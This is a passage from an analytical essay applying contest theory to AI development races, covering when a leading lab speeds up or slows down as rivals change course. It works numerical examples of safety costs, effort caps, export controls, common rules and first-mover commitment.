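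In their model, states make a single choice and cannot decide to reveal their capability or spy on each other. A later paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies rivals who watch each other over time. Two firms that both risk causing a disaster each decide when to stop developing, and each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is very long, both may race forever. Shortening it can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm prefers to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. Once the delay is short enough, early stopping becomes possible again. This reversal occurs when each firm moderately trusts that the other is rational.

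AI developers today can see the models their rivals have released, but not the more capable ones those rivals may be using internally. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine this problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The longer a developer waits to release a model, the larger the lead it can build before its rival can react, and the harder it is for the two to keep to a slower pace. The delay also means that each developer's estimate of the lead may be months out of date.

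### What an analyst needs to find out

To judge who the favorite is, and whether the developers see it the same way, an analyst needs to know:

- The current gap, including unreleased models, and whether the developer in front can live off its lead or will keep it only by continuing at the same speed.
- How fast each side's resources are growing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* combines computing power, research progress and GDP into a single capability gap. It is better to separate them, because a leader may offset past progress by spending less, while a lasting advantage in resources continues to improve its odds.
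- The stakes for each side, meaning how much better off it would be if it won than if it lost. A laggard with more at stake may be the favorite.
- The cost of effort, including the price of chips, energy and staff, and how much progress each side gets from them. Equal budgets do not imply equal odds.
- What each side believes about its own chances. Investment plans and internal assessments are probably better evidence than public statements, since a developer that wants government support has a reason to exaggerate how close its rival is.

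## Checking that the rule applies

So far, the signs of the two responses have come from the ratio and difference forms, formulas that economists use partly because they are easy to work with. Nobody can observe the formula behind a real AI race, so an analyst needs to know how much the signs depend on it. With two developers, they depend on it fairly little, provided that both face the same kind of luck. The rule is less reliable when the developers take different kinds of risk. With three or more serious competitors, even the leader may speed up when a rival slows down.

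### Luck of the same kind

In Kirkegaard's general model, a player's effort determines how likely each level of performance is, and the best performance wins. Kirkegaard calls the link between effort and these likelihoods the player's performance technology. Two examples are the repeated attempts that underlie the lottery contest and the probit form, in which performance is effort plus luck.

Both technologies have a property that Chade and Swinkels introduced in 2020 and named "no upward crossing". An extra unit of effort adds some amount to a player's chance of clearing a performance threshold. The property holds if the amount added when effort is already high, as a fraction of the amount added when effort is low, is larger for higher thresholds.

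Suppose a lab makes independent attempts at a new training method and keeps the best one. If the threshold for success is low enough that half of all attempts clear it, the second attempt adds 25 percentage points to the lab's chance of success, while the eleventh adds only 0.05 points, because by then the lab has almost certainly succeeded. If the threshold is so high that only one attempt in ten clears it, the second attempt adds 9 points and the eleventh still adds 3.5. Extra effort by a lab that is already working hard is therefore nearly worthless when the threshold is low, but when it is high, the eleventh attempt is still worth more than a third as much as the second.

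In a contest, the threshold is the rival's performance, and it tends to rise when the rival works harder. This favors extra effort by the player who is already making more, because that player's next unit of effort counts for relatively more against high thresholds.

The proof turns this intuition into a comparison of the two cross-partials. Let F(x|e) be the probability that a player who makes effort e performs no better than x, and let f(x|e) be the corresponding density. If both players have the same technology, player 1 wins with probability

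p₁ = ∫ F(x|e₂) f(x|e₁) dx

Writing Fₑ and fₑ for the derivatives with respect to effort, player 1's cross-partial is

∂²p₁/∂e₁∂e₂ = ∫ Fₑ(x|e₂) fₑ(x|e₁) dx

and player 2's is the same expression with the two efforts exchanged. Fₑ is negative, because more effort makes a poor performance less likely. No upward crossing, in its strict form, means that the ratio fₑ/Fₑ rises with effort at every x. So if player 1 makes more effort,

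fₑ(x|e₁) / Fₑ(x|e₁) > fₑ(x|e₂) / Fₑ(x|e₂)

Multiplying both sides by Fₑ(x|e₁)Fₑ(x|e₂), which is positive as the product of two negative numbers, gives

Fₑ(x|e₂) fₑ(x|e₁) > Fₑ(x|e₁) fₑ(x|e₂)

The left side is the integrand of player 1's cross-partial and the right side is the integrand of player 2's, so player 1's cross-partial is larger. Since the two add up to zero, player 1's is positive and player 2's is negative. Player 1 is also the favorite, because when both players have the same technology, the one who makes more effort is more likely to win.

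The players do not have to be equals for the rule to apply. Kirkegaard's theorem covers what the paper calls homogeneous technologies, where a player's effort produces an impact, and the same impact gives either player the same spread of performances. All the advantages in the previous section are compatible with this, but the rule then depends on who has more impact instead of who makes more effort.

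### Luck that breaks the rule

Chade and Swinkels say that the no-upward-crossing property holds for every distribution they know of that is common in economic applications. This is only partly reassuring, since economists also choose distributions for convenience. In the difference form, the property requires the distribution of luck to have a single peak and tails that are not too heavy, and luck in AI research may have neither feature.

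Heavy tails, where very large strokes of luck are fairly common, don't necessarily break the rule. Kirkegaard analyzes a contest with Pareto-distributed luck, in which the property fails but the favorite still views efforts as complements. Luck in this example has a worst possible value, so more effort also raises a player's worst possible performance. When the underdog works harder, it becomes more likely to beat the favorite's worst performance, which gives the favorite an extra reason to work harder too.

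Two humps are more troublesome. Suppose that each of two labs has an even chance of a breakthrough worth 50 points of performance, and that the rest of the difference in their luck is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 10. A lab whose effort puts it 40 points ahead wins 79% of the time, and it loses mainly when only its rival has a breakthrough. One more unit of effort adds 0.6 percentage points to its chance of winning. If the rival cuts its effort by 10, the lead grows to 50 and the next unit adds 1.0 points, because the leader is now close to being able to win even when only its rival has a breakthrough. The favorite therefore raises its effort when the underdog cuts back, assuming that its costs rise steeply enough to have stopped it from building the larger lead already. With a lead of 10 or 60, the favorite responds in the usual direction, so the case to check for is a lead slightly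 smaller than the value of one breakthrough.

The signs can also reverse at every pair of unequal efforts. Kirkegaard takes an example from Chade and Swinkels in which working harder makes the next unit of effort more useful against low thresholds and less useful against high ones, so that effort does more to prevent failures than to produce outstanding results. When both players have this technology, player 1's cross-partial is

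∂²p₁/∂e₁∂e₂ = (e₂ − e₁) / 45

This is negative for the favorite. It has the same form as the reversal that Sorokin and Matros built for patent races with weak protection. The best response first falls and then rises as the rival works harder, but it changes very little. If a player's payoff is its chance of winning minus the square of its effort, its best effort is 0.1667 against a rival who makes no effort, 0.1665 against one who matches it, and 0.1671 against one who makes the greatest effort the example allows, 0.48. Chade and Swinkels constructed the distribution as a counterexample, so it shows that a reversal is possible but gives no reason to expect a large one.

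A contest can also fall between the usual signs and the reversed ones, with neither player responding to the other at all. *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2023) studies players who draw their performance from either a good distribution or a bad one. Effort raises the chance of drawing from the good distribution but does not change either distribution. For example, a firm might search for a subcontractor, who may turn out to be good or bad and whose work then determines the firm's performance.

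With two players the calculation is short. Let q₁ and q₂ be their chances of a good draw. Suppose that a good draw beats a bad one 90% of the time, and that two draws of the same kind give even odds. Then

p₁ = 0.5 + 0.4(q₁ − q₂)

If q₁ is 60% and q₂ is 30%, player 1 wins 62% of the time. Raising q₁ by one percentage point raises that chance by 0.4 points, whatever q₂ is, so player 1 has no reason to change its effort when player 2 does. An AI race would resemble this model if spending mainly raised the chance of getting one thing right, such as the choice of a research direction, and the details of how well it went mattered little. A rule that slowed one developer would then not change the other's speed.

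### Different kinds of risk

Technologies are heterogeneous when the players differ in more than how much impact they have. For example, a cautious product developer may be unable to reproduce an unconventional developer's results at any level of effort, because the unconventional developer's results vary more. Kirkegaard finds that when technologies are heterogeneous, the favorite may view efforts as substitutes.

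Suppose one lab scales up a proven method while its rival bets on a new one that would win outright if it worked. The bet has a 20% chance of success. If it fails, the first lab has an 80% chance of winning, so its overall chance is 64%, which makes it the favorite. The favorite's effort matters only when the bet fails, so raising the 80% by one point adds 0.8 points to its overall chance. If the underdog puts less into the bet and the chance of success drops to 10%, the same improvement adds 0.9 points. The favorite therefore has more reason to speed up when the underdog slows down. A successful bet helps the underdog most when it would otherwise lose, so the underdog has less reason to back the bet if the favorite slows down.

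Part of this result still holds for heterogeneous technologies if, as Kirkegaard assumes, a better performance is always stronger evidence of high effort. A player's best response then has at most one peak as the rival's effort grows, so a player that has begun to cut back keeps cutting back. But the peak need not come where the odds are even. In a difference-form contest, it comes at the effort gap where near-ties are most common, and if one side's luck is lopsided, the odds at that gap will usually favor one of the players. An analyst who suspects that the players face different kinds of risk should therefore compare the value of the next unit of effort before and after the rival's change, as in the example, instead of using the odds to infer whether the player will raise or cut its effort.

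Kirkegaard also identifies a class of heterogeneous contests, called ordered contests, in which the rule holds at equilibrium. In these, one player is at least as strong as the other in every respect that matters:

- At equal effort, it tends to perform better.
- An extra unit of effort raises its performance at least as much, at every level of performance.
- Its extra effort counts for relatively more against high thresholds than the other player's does.
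- It values winning at least as much, and effort costs both players the same.

If each player's payoff also has a single peak in its own effort, the stronger player works at least as hard as the weaker one in equilibrium. Whenever it works harder, it is the favorite and views efforts as complements.

The requirement about extra effort is easy to overlook. In one of Kirkegaard's examples, performance is effort times a random multiplier, plus some separate luck. In an AI race, the multiplier might be how well a research program turns computing power into progress, and the separate luck might be a gain that doesn't depend on how hard the developer works. If one developer's advantage is a higher average multiplier, the contest is ordered. If its advantage lies only in the separate luck, an extra unit of effort does more for the other developer, which may then have the stronger incentive to work.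 A lead that doesn't come from effort is therefore weaker grounds for applying the rule.

A difference in luck alone can also make one player the favorite. Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler showed in 2022 that two players with the same prize, the same costs and the same way of turning effort and luck into performance make equal efforts even if one tends to be luckier. Kirkegaard adds that if higher values of luck are always relatively more likely for the luckier player, that player is the favorite and views efforts as complements, even though its budget is no larger than its rival's.

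### Three or more developers

With two players, whatever one gains in probability the other loses, and this is what forces their responses apart. A third player breaks that link. In a lottery contest with any number of players, let E be everyone's total effort. Player 1's chance of winning is e₁/E, so its marginal gain is (E − e₁)/E². A change in player 2's effort affects this only through E, and differentiating again gives

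∂²p₁/∂e₁∂e₂ = (2e₁ − E) / E³

Player 1 views efforts as complements only if it makes more than half of the total effort, meaning its chance of winning is above one half. With two players, 2e₁ − E equals e₁ − e₂, which gives the earlier formula. Other ratio forms give the same condition, with f(e) in place of effort. As with two players, effort is worth most to a player when its odds against the rest of the field are even. A lab with a 40% chance gets closer to even odds when any of its rivals slows down, so its next unit of effort becomes more valuable.

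If three labs have chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, none of them is above one half, and each speeds up when a rival shows restraint. The slope of each lab's best response is its own effort minus its rivals' total, divided by twice that total:

| Lab's chance of winning | Slope of best response | Response to a small cut by one rival |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.17 | Adds 17% of the cut |
| 35% | −0.23 | Adds 23% of the cut |
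| 25% | −0.33 | Adds 33% of the cut |

These figures hold the remaining lab's effort fixed. The first lab's slope is negative only because the third lab is in the race. If only the first two labs were racing, with efforts of 40 and 35, the first would have a 53% chance of winning and a slope of +0.07, so it would slow down slightly when the second did.

Three equal labs also behave differently from two, which do not respond to each other's small cuts. With three, each slope is −1/4, so if one lab cuts its effort by $10 million, each of the others has reason to add about $2.5 million. The fear that equal competitors will take advantage of restraint is therefore justified with three labs, though not in the two-player lottery contest. In Gan's model, three evenly matched labs can respond to a cut by either raising or lowering their effort, but that model also includes a hazard that all the labs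 share.

In Gan's calibration, a lab ahead of two tied rivals needs a lead of about nine months to have a 50% chance of winning, the point at which it starts to follow its rivals. With a shorter lead, the effect on its chance of winning gives it a reason to speed up when one of them slows down.

Outside the ratio forms, Kirkegaard proves a weaker result for players with homogeneous technologies. In any pair, the player who is less likely to win views the pair's efforts as substitutes, and if the two are equally likely to win, both do. This is because when player 1 works harder, player 3's chance of winning falls, which leaves less for player 2 to take from player 3 by working harder. The cross-partials of players 1 and 2 therefore have a negative sum, so at least one of them is negative and both may be. The sign of the stronger player's cross-partial is not settled in general, but it is more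 likely to be negative the harder the pair's common rivals work.

A chance of winning above one half may not be enough, either. In the mixture model, two players do not respond to each other. But Kirkegaard shows that when there are three or more players with the same good and bad distributions, all of them view efforts as substitutes, even one who is almost certain to win.

Dixit showed that in a contest with many players, if none of a player's rivals is odds-on, meaning more likely than not to win, the player gains by committing to more effort than it would make in equilibrium. It gains because, by the formula above, each rival would respond to the extra effort by doing less. The same logic works against restraint, because a lab that commits to less effort gives each of those rivals a reason to do more.

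A rule that slows several labs at once can have a different effect from one that slows a single lab. In the earlier example, the leading lab's effort is 40 and its two rivals' combined effort is 60. If a rule forces both rivals to slow down, the leader's best response rises at first, peaking at about 42 when the rivals' total has also fallen to about 42. Below that, the leader is the favorite and starts to ease off, but its effort does not drop below the original 40 until the rivals' total is under 27, which is less than half of what it was.

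Gama and Rietzke (2017), in *Robust Comparative Statics in Contests*, give a test for such large changes that works for any ratio form and any cost of effort that never falls as effort rises. The test compares the player's best effort before the change times its best effort after it with the rivals' total effort before the change times their total after it, where each effort is weighted by how much it counts. If the player's product is smaller than the rivals', the player does not slow down when they do. If it is larger, the player does not speed up. In the example, cutting the rivals' effort to 30 raises the leader's to 40.7. The leader's product is about 1,630 and the rivals' is 1,800, so the test correctly predicts that the leader will not slow down.

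Their model also allows for nobody winning, as when every firm in a patent race fails. They represent this with a constant in the denominator of the contest success function, which has the same effect as a rival whose effort never changes. If two labs have 40% and 35% chances of winning, and there is a 25% chance that neither wins, both view efforts as substitutes, just as they would with a third lab in the race. A two-developer race therefore follows Dixit's rule only if the leader has more than a 50% chance of winning.

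All of these results assume that only first place counts. *Player strength and effort in contests* shows that when at least three players differ in their luck, the stronger players work harder if the winner takes everything, but the weaker players work harder if everyone except the last gets the same prize. A market with room for several leading developers may be closer to the second case, so the developer with the best prospects may not be the one spending the most.

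### Comparing equilibria when responses change direction

Economists have standard methods for predicting how an equilibrium moves when every player views efforts as complements at all levels, or every player views them as substitutes at all levels. Contests satisfy neither condition, because a player's best response rises and then falls as the rival's effort increases, making efforts complements over one range and substitutes over another. Several papers show what an analyst can still conclude.

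Malueg and Yates (2005), in *Equilibria and comparative statics in two-player contests*, focus on contests where the odds depend only on the ratio of the two efforts, though the same ratio may give one player better odds than it gives the other. As Kirkegaard summarizes their results, best responses are hump-shaped, and the effect of a change depends on which player views efforts as complements at the equilibrium. They do not say whether that player is the favorite, but Kirkegaard's theorem establishes whether it is for homogeneous technologies. Kirkegaard also finds that a two-player contest in this family has at most one equilibrium in which both players make some effort, if each player always has a single best response. In that case, an analyst need not worry that a policy will move the players from one such equilibrium to another.

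For identical players, Gama and Rietzke use the fact that nobody's chance of winning is above one half when all make the same effort. An equilibrium with equal efforts must therefore lie where best responses are flat or falling, so the rising part does not matter. There, a larger prize never lowers anyone's effort, and an additional competitor never raises the effort of existing players. Earlier work reached similar conclusions by assuming diminishing returns to effort. Gama and Rietzke do not need that assumption, which makes their results useful for AI, where returns to scale may be increasing. Increasing returns do change some familiar results. A larger prize can leave every player worse off, because the loss from extra competition exceeds the gain from the larger prize, and total effort can fall as more players join. *Monotone comparative statics in games with non-monotonic best-replies*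 (Gama and Rietzke, 2019) applies the same approach to firms that compete by choosing quantities. *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests* (Jensen, 2015) covers players who differ, including those in patent races.

These predictions rule out a change in one direction, but they don't guarantee a change in the other. In an example from the 2017 paper, the prize is worth 10 and the cost of the next unit of effort jumps from 0.5 to 4 once a player's effort reaches 1. Whether there are two players or ten, each chooses an effort of exactly 1, because the value of another unit lies between those two costs. A developer that already uses every chip it can get at the normal price is in a similar position. A modest change in a rival's speed changes the value of another chip, but not enough to make the developer buy more or leave any idle, so its speed stays the same whether it is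 the favorite or the underdog.

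## Following a safety policy through both responses

A safety policy often acts on one developer directly and reaches the other only through the race. To work out its full effect in a two-developer contest, an analyst can take four steps:

1. Find which developer's cost, prize or permitted effort the policy changes.
2. Work out that developer's direct reaction, meaning how it would change its effort if its rival did nothing. A higher cost or a smaller prize makes it slow down, and a lower cost or a larger prize makes it speed up.
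3. Apply the rival's sign. If the rival is the favorite, it moves in the same direction as the first developer. If it is the underdog, it moves in the opposite direction.
4. Solve for the new equilibrium, and check who the favorite is there.

The last step matters partly because the first developer also reacts to its rival's response. If b₁ and b₂ are the slopes of the two best responses, a small direct reaction of D ends up as

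D / (1 − b₁b₂)

The slopes have opposite signs, so the denominator is greater than 1, and the feedback shrinks the direct reaction without reversing it. In the earlier lottery contest with prizes of $3 billion and $1 billion, the slopes are +1 and −1/3, so three quarters of the direct reaction remains. Suppose a new cost would make the favorite cut its effort by $10 million if the underdog did nothing. After both sides adjust, the favorite cuts $7.5 million and the underdog adds $2.5 million, so total effort falls by $5 million. If the cost instead falls on the underdog and has the same direct effect, both cut $7.5 million, and total effort falls by $15 million.

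### Changing costs and prizes

Larger changes call for the exact solution. In a lottery contest with equally productive efforts and effective prizes V₁ and V₂, the equilibrium efforts are

e₁ = V₁²V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)² and e₂ = V₁V₂² / (V₁ + V₂)²

The table starts from the same $3 billion and $1 billion contest and changes one or both effective prizes. One unit is the amount of effort $1 billion bought before the policy.

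| Policy | Effective prizes | Favorite's effort | Underdog's effort | Total effort | Favorite's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 1 | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.750 | 75% |
| Cost on the favorite | 2 and 1 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 67% |
| Cost on the underdog | 3 and 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.061 | 0.429 | 86% |
| Help for the underdog | 3 and 2 | 0.720 | 0.480 | 1.200 | 60% |
| Help for the favorite | 4 and 1 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.800 | 80% |
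| Same percentage cost on both | 2 and 0.67 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 75% |

A rule that raises the favorite's costs by half cuts its effective prize from 3 to 2. If the underdog's effort stayed the same, the favorite would cut its own from 0.563 to 0.425. But the race is now closer, so the underdog increases its effort, and the favorite reverses a little of its cut. The underdog's increase offsets about 29% of the favorite's final cut, and total effort falls by 11%.

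An analyst who tracked only spending would wrongly conclude that this policy had made both developers speed up. The favorite makes 21% less effort, but each unit now costs $1.5 billion, so its spending rises from about $560 million to $670 million.

Doubling the underdog's costs cuts its effective prize to 0.5, which is less than the favorite's original effort of 0.563. If the favorite kept its effort at that level, the underdog would do best to give up. But a favorite with no active rival would cut its effort to almost nothing, which would give the underdog a reason to compete again, so the favorite's effort settles at 0.367 and the underdog's at 0.061. The favorite's cut is about one and a half times the underdog's.

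Help for the underdog has the opposite effect. If a subsidy halves the underdog's costs, both developers speed up, and total effort rises by 60%. Access to the favorite's training methods, for example, could also make the underdog's effort more productive. If each unit of its effort then counts three times as much, the odds become even. The underdog's effort rises to 0.25, which now counts as 0.75, and the favorite raises its own effort to 0.75.

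Kirkegaard names two of the patterns in the table. In the collective discouragement effect, both players reduce their effort when the underdog becomes weaker or values winning less. In the collective disparity effect, when the favorite becomes stronger, it works harder, the underdog works less, and the odds become more uneven. A cost on the favorite reverses the disparity effect. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found the same directions of change for the Tullock contest over a range of exponents. Kirkegaard's proofs cover the much wider class of two-player contests in which both players face the same kind of luck, but they establish only the direction of each change.

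Contest theorists often assume that effort is good, because employers want their staff to work hard and tournament organizers want strong performances. Kirkegaard therefore suggests promising the underdog a bonus if the regulator gains from both players' efforts. In an AI race, such a bonus would speed up both developers, so a regulator who wants a slower race should do the reverse.

A regulator can also reduce the stakes by making losing less bad. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a country gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W measures the winner's advantage. An agreement to share the benefits of AI would lower W. In the lottery contest, suppose each developer knew it would receive a third of the value of winning even if it lost. Only the other two thirds would depend on the result, so the effective prizes would fall to 2 and 0.67. Both developers would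 cut their effort by a third, just as they would if their costs rose by half, and the odds would stay the same.

### Capping the favorite's effort

A cap sets the favorite's effort directly. The underdog's best response then depends only on the cap, and the favorite cannot take back any of its cut. With the underdog's prize at 1, a cap of c leads the underdog to choose √c − c, so total effort is √c. For caps below the favorite's original effort of 0.563, the results are:

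| Cap on the favorite | Underdog's effort | Total effort | Capped developer's chance of winning | Share of the cut that the underdog offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.188 | 0.750 | 75% | – |
| 0.40 | 0.232 | 0.632 | 63% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 0.216 | 0.316 | 32% | 6% |

As in the earlier example of a forced cut, the underdog speeds up as the cap falls to 0.25, where the two are level. Below 0.25 it is the favorite, so it slows down as the cap falls further. An analyst who assumed it still responded like an underdog would expect it to make more effort at a cap of 0.10 than at 0.25, but it makes less.

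As the original underdog eases off, its effort stays above the uncapped level of 0.188 until the cap falls below 0.0625, a ninth of the favorite's effort before the cap. Even at its peak, the underdog's effort is only a third higher than it was without a cap. Total effort falls at every step, so in this contest a cap on the favorite always slows the race as a whole, even when it makes the underdog speed up.

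A severe cap has the smallest offset but most reduces the capped developer's chance of winning. A government that cares which side wins might therefore accept a cap of 0.40 and reject one of 0.10, even though its rival would speed up more in response to the looser cap.

The cap of 0.10 has the same effect as the earlier case of a complete pause by a leader with a head start of 0.10.

If a cost pushes the original favorite's effective prize below 1, the other developer becomes the favorite. At an effective prize of 0.5, the original favorite's effort is 0.111 and the original underdog's is 0.222, which is again below the underdog's peak effort of 0.25.

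### Inequality and total effort

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, find no general support across the standard models for the usual argument that an uneven race is a slow one. In that argument, the weaker side gets discouraged and the favorite then relaxes, so total effort falls.

In the lottery contest, total effort is

e₁ + e₂ = V₁V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)

which is half the harmonic mean of the effective prizes. Raising either prize raises total effort, whether it makes the players more equal or less. In the policy table, a cost on the underdog and help for the favorite both make the contest more uneven, but total effort falls to 0.43 with the cost and rises to 0.80 with the help.

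The answer also depends on what is held fixed as the developers become less equal. If their effective prizes average 2, total effort is 1.0 when the prizes are equal and 0.75 when they are 3 and 1, consistent with the usual argument. But if winning is worth 1 to both developers and only their costs differ, total effort is 1 / (c₁ + c₂), so moving part of the cost from one developer to the other changes their chances of winning but not total effort.

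When the stakes differ, the effect of a cost does depend on who bears it. In the $3 billion and $1 billion contest, raising the favorite's costs by half reduces total effort by 11%. Raising the underdog's costs by half reduces it by 27%, because the favorite also cuts its effort. Raising both reduces it by 33%, so most of the reduction from a common cost comes from the underdog's share.

The effect differs in other models. In a lottery contest between two players who value winning equally, any inequality in how productive their effort is lowers total effort, whereas any such inequality raises it in the tournament that Drugov and Ryvkin use as their opening example. When one player's effort counts for 10% more in that tournament and the other's for 9% less, the stronger player wins 88% of the time, yet total effort is about half a percent higher than when the players are equal.

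Drugov and Ryvkin add that their results are not an argument against policies that level a contest, because such policies may have other justifications and the usual argument may hold in a particular case. An AI race does not necessarily slow down when the lead grows or speed up when a policy narrows it. In the table, a cost on the favorite and help for the underdog both narrow the odds, but the cost slows the race and the help speeds it up.

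### Unilateral rules, export controls and common rules

These cases leave out the risk of a shared catastrophe, which can change how each developer responds. Even so, the contest alone is enough to distinguish three kinds of policy that are easy to confuse.

A unilateral rule restrains only one developer. If that developer is the favorite, the rival speeds up and cancels part of the safety gain. With fixed budgets split between speed and safety, the cost imposed on the favorite in the table would move 0.118 units from speed to safety at the favorite and 0.035 units from safety to speed at the rival, for a net safety gain of 0.083. If the rule restrains the underdog, the favorite slows down too, but the underdog's already poor chance of winning gets worse. A domestic safety rule can therefore make a foreign rival speed up or slow down, depending on whether the country's own developer is expected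 to win.

A safety rule that covers only one company can do more harm when the companies are partners instead of rivals. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use. If a weak safety minimum applies only to the adapter, the builder can invest less in safety and leave the adapter to make up the difference. The final product may then be less safe than it would be without the rule.

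Even a helpful response from rivals may not make up for leaving them out of a rule. Gan calculates what happens when one of three equal labs restrains itself, in a model that does include catastrophe risk. At first, each lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its share to 0.06%, the others cut theirs to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. If all three cut their shares to 0.06%, the probability would fall to 6%, so one lab's restraint leads to about 27% of that reduction. If one lab cuts its share to 5% or 10% instead, the reduction is still less than a third of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

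Export controls are a unilateral policy aimed at a rival. Restricting chip sales to a laggard raises its cost of effort. If the laggard is also the underdog, both developers slow down, which is the collective discouragement effect. In the table, doubling the underdog's costs raises the favorite's chance of winning from 75% to 86%, while the favorite's own effort falls by about a third. A government that expects the controls to produce the largest possible lead may be disappointed, because its own developer uses part of the advantage to save effort, though this reduction in effort benefits safety.

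The result changes if the laggard is the favorite. In the earlier example of a leader with a head start of 0.1 and a laggard with 1.5 at stake, the leader's effort is 0.14 and the laggard's is 0.36. If export controls raise the laggard's costs by a quarter, its effort falls to about 0.30, but the leader's rises slightly, to about 0.15. Total effort still falls, but the developer with the better models speeds up.

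Controls may also change how much the laggard wants to win. Suppose they raise the underdog's costs by half, but its government concludes that losing would be twice as bad, so the value of winning doubles. The underdog's effective prize then rises from 1 to 1.33. Its effort increases from 0.19 to 0.28, and the favorite's increases from 0.56 to 0.64. An analyst should estimate the effect on stakes as well as on costs. If the stakes rise by a larger percentage than the costs, the controls lead both sides to increase their effort.

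The effect of a common rule, one that applies to both developers, depends on how the regulator writes it. Raising both developers' costs by the same percentage doesn't change their odds. In the table, each developer gets a third less effort but spends the same amount of money and has the same chance of winning as before, so neither is worse off.

A limit that requires each developer to cut its effort by a third produces the same efforts and also saves them money. The favorite's expected payoff rises from about $1.69 billion to $1.88 billion, and the underdog's doubles from about $63 million to $125 million. As in the election example, though, the limit needs enforcement, because each developer would prefer to exceed it if the other complied. The favorite would choose an effort of 0.49 instead of the permitted 0.375, and the underdog would choose 0.24 instead of 0.125. A higher cost needs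 no limit on effort, because each developer chooses the lower effort itself, but someone still has to make sure that both developers pay.

A common cap, which sets the same maximum for both developers, may restrain only one of them. At a cap of 0.40, the underdog can still speed up from 0.188 to 0.232, as it would if the rule applied only to the favorite. The cap restrains both developers only if it is below 0.25. A limit on training compute that only the largest developer would otherwise exceed is therefore unilateral in practice, even if the law applies to every developer.

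In some contests, a common cap can increase total effort. *Caps on Political Lobbying*, by Che and Gale, studies lobbyists competing for a political prize that always goes to whoever spends more. When the prize is worth 3 to the favorite and 1 to the underdog, their formulas give average spending of 0.50 for the favorite and 0.17 for the underdog, who often stays out because the favorite is likely to outspend it. Under a common cap of 0.45, the favorite can no longer outspend an underdog who spends up to the cap. Both spend the full 0.45, each has an even chance of winning, and total spending rises from 0.67 to 0.90. Che and Gale note that limits on research and development spending could bring an innovation sooner for the same reason.

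Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that this perverse effect does not occur in the lottery contest, where spending more improves the odds without guaranteeing a win. An analyst who recommends a common cap on AI development should therefore ask how much a small lead matters. If the developer slightly ahead takes nearly everything, a loose cap could bring a discouraged laggard back into the race at full speed. In Che and Gale's contest, a cap of 0.30 would avoid the perverse effect, because total spending would be 0.60, less than without a cap.

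## Who commits first

The analysis so far assumes that each developer takes its rival's effort as given. A developer that commits publicly before its rival decides can instead choose its effort with the rival's response in mind. A safety pledge or a long-term contract for chips may work this way. In a two-player contest, the ability to commit gives the favorite a reason to speed up and the underdog a reason to slow down.

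### What the first mover gains

Suppose that player 1 is the first mover, meaning that it commits to an effort and player 2 sees it before choosing its own. Another unit of effort now affects player 1's payoff in two ways:

du₁/de₁ = ∂u₁/∂e₁ + (∂u₁/∂e₂) · (de₂/de₁)

The first term is the direct effect, which is zero at the equilibrium of the simultaneous game because player 1 is choosing its best effort. The second term is the effect through player 2's response. More effort by player 2 always hurts player 1, so player 1 gains by raising or lowering its own effort, whichever makes player 2 do less.

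A favorite who moves first commits to more effort than in the simultaneous game, because the underdog responds by doing less. An underdog who moves first commits to less effort, since this leads the favorite to do less too. Dixit proved this for the ratio and difference forms, and Kirkegaard extends it to other two-player contests in which both players face the same kind of luck. Kirkegaard's general result covers only commitments near the simultaneous equilibrium, and a very large move in the opposite direction might leave the first mover even better off.

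In the lottery contest, an exact solution removes that doubt. After player 2 responds, total effort is √(V₂e₁), so player 1 wins with probability √(e₁/V₂). Its payoff is V₁√(e₁/V₂) − e₁, which is highest at

e₁ = V₁² / (4V₂)

Romano and Yildirim (2005), in *On the endogeneity of Cournot–Nash and Stackelberg equilibria*, give the same formula. It holds as long as the first mover's prize is less than twice its rival's. With effective prizes of 1.5 for the favorite and 1 for the underdog, the results are:

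| Order of moves | Favorite's effort | Underdog's effort | Total effort | Favorite's chance of winning | Favorite's payoff | Underdog's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.360 | 0.240 | 0.600 | 60% | 0.540 | 0.160 |
| Favorite first | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.750 | 75% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| Underdog first | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 67% | 0.667 | 0.167 |

A favorite that moves first puts in 56% more effort than in the simultaneous game, but its payoff rises by only 4% because the extra effort offsets most of the gain from better odds. The underdog's payoff falls by more than half. When the underdog moves first, it cuts its effort by almost a third and the favorite cuts its own by 7%. The underdog wins less often, but it saves slightly more in effort than it loses in expected winnings. Both players do better when the underdog moves first than when the favorite does or when they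 move simultaneously.

Total effort in these sequential games is half the first mover's prize, so it is higher when the player with the larger prize moves first. When both players move simultaneously, total effort falls between the totals for the two orders of play.

When the prizes are further apart, the favorite can make its rival give up by moving first. With prizes of 3 and 1, the favorite commits to an effort of 1 and the underdog makes no effort. The favorite wins for certain and nets 2, compared with 1.69 in the simultaneous game. It would still rather move second, because the underdog would then commit to 0.083, and the favorite would respond with 0.417 and net 2.08.

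### When the players choose the order

A player in a contest may gain more from moving second than from moving first. Economists once overlooked this when they argued that, since each player gains from moving first, all of them would rush to do so and end up moving together. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) describes that argument as the usual reason for studying simultaneous contests.

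Baik and Shogren (1992), in a comment on Dixit's paper, and Leininger (1993) independently added a stage in which each player announces whether it will act early or late. If both choose the same time, they play the simultaneous game. With the payoffs in the table, the underdog does better by acting early whatever the favorite does. It gets 0.16 instead of 0.0625 if the favorite acts early, and 0.167 instead of 0.16 if the favorite acts late. Knowing this, the favorite waits, because it gets 0.667 from acting late and 0.54 from acting early.

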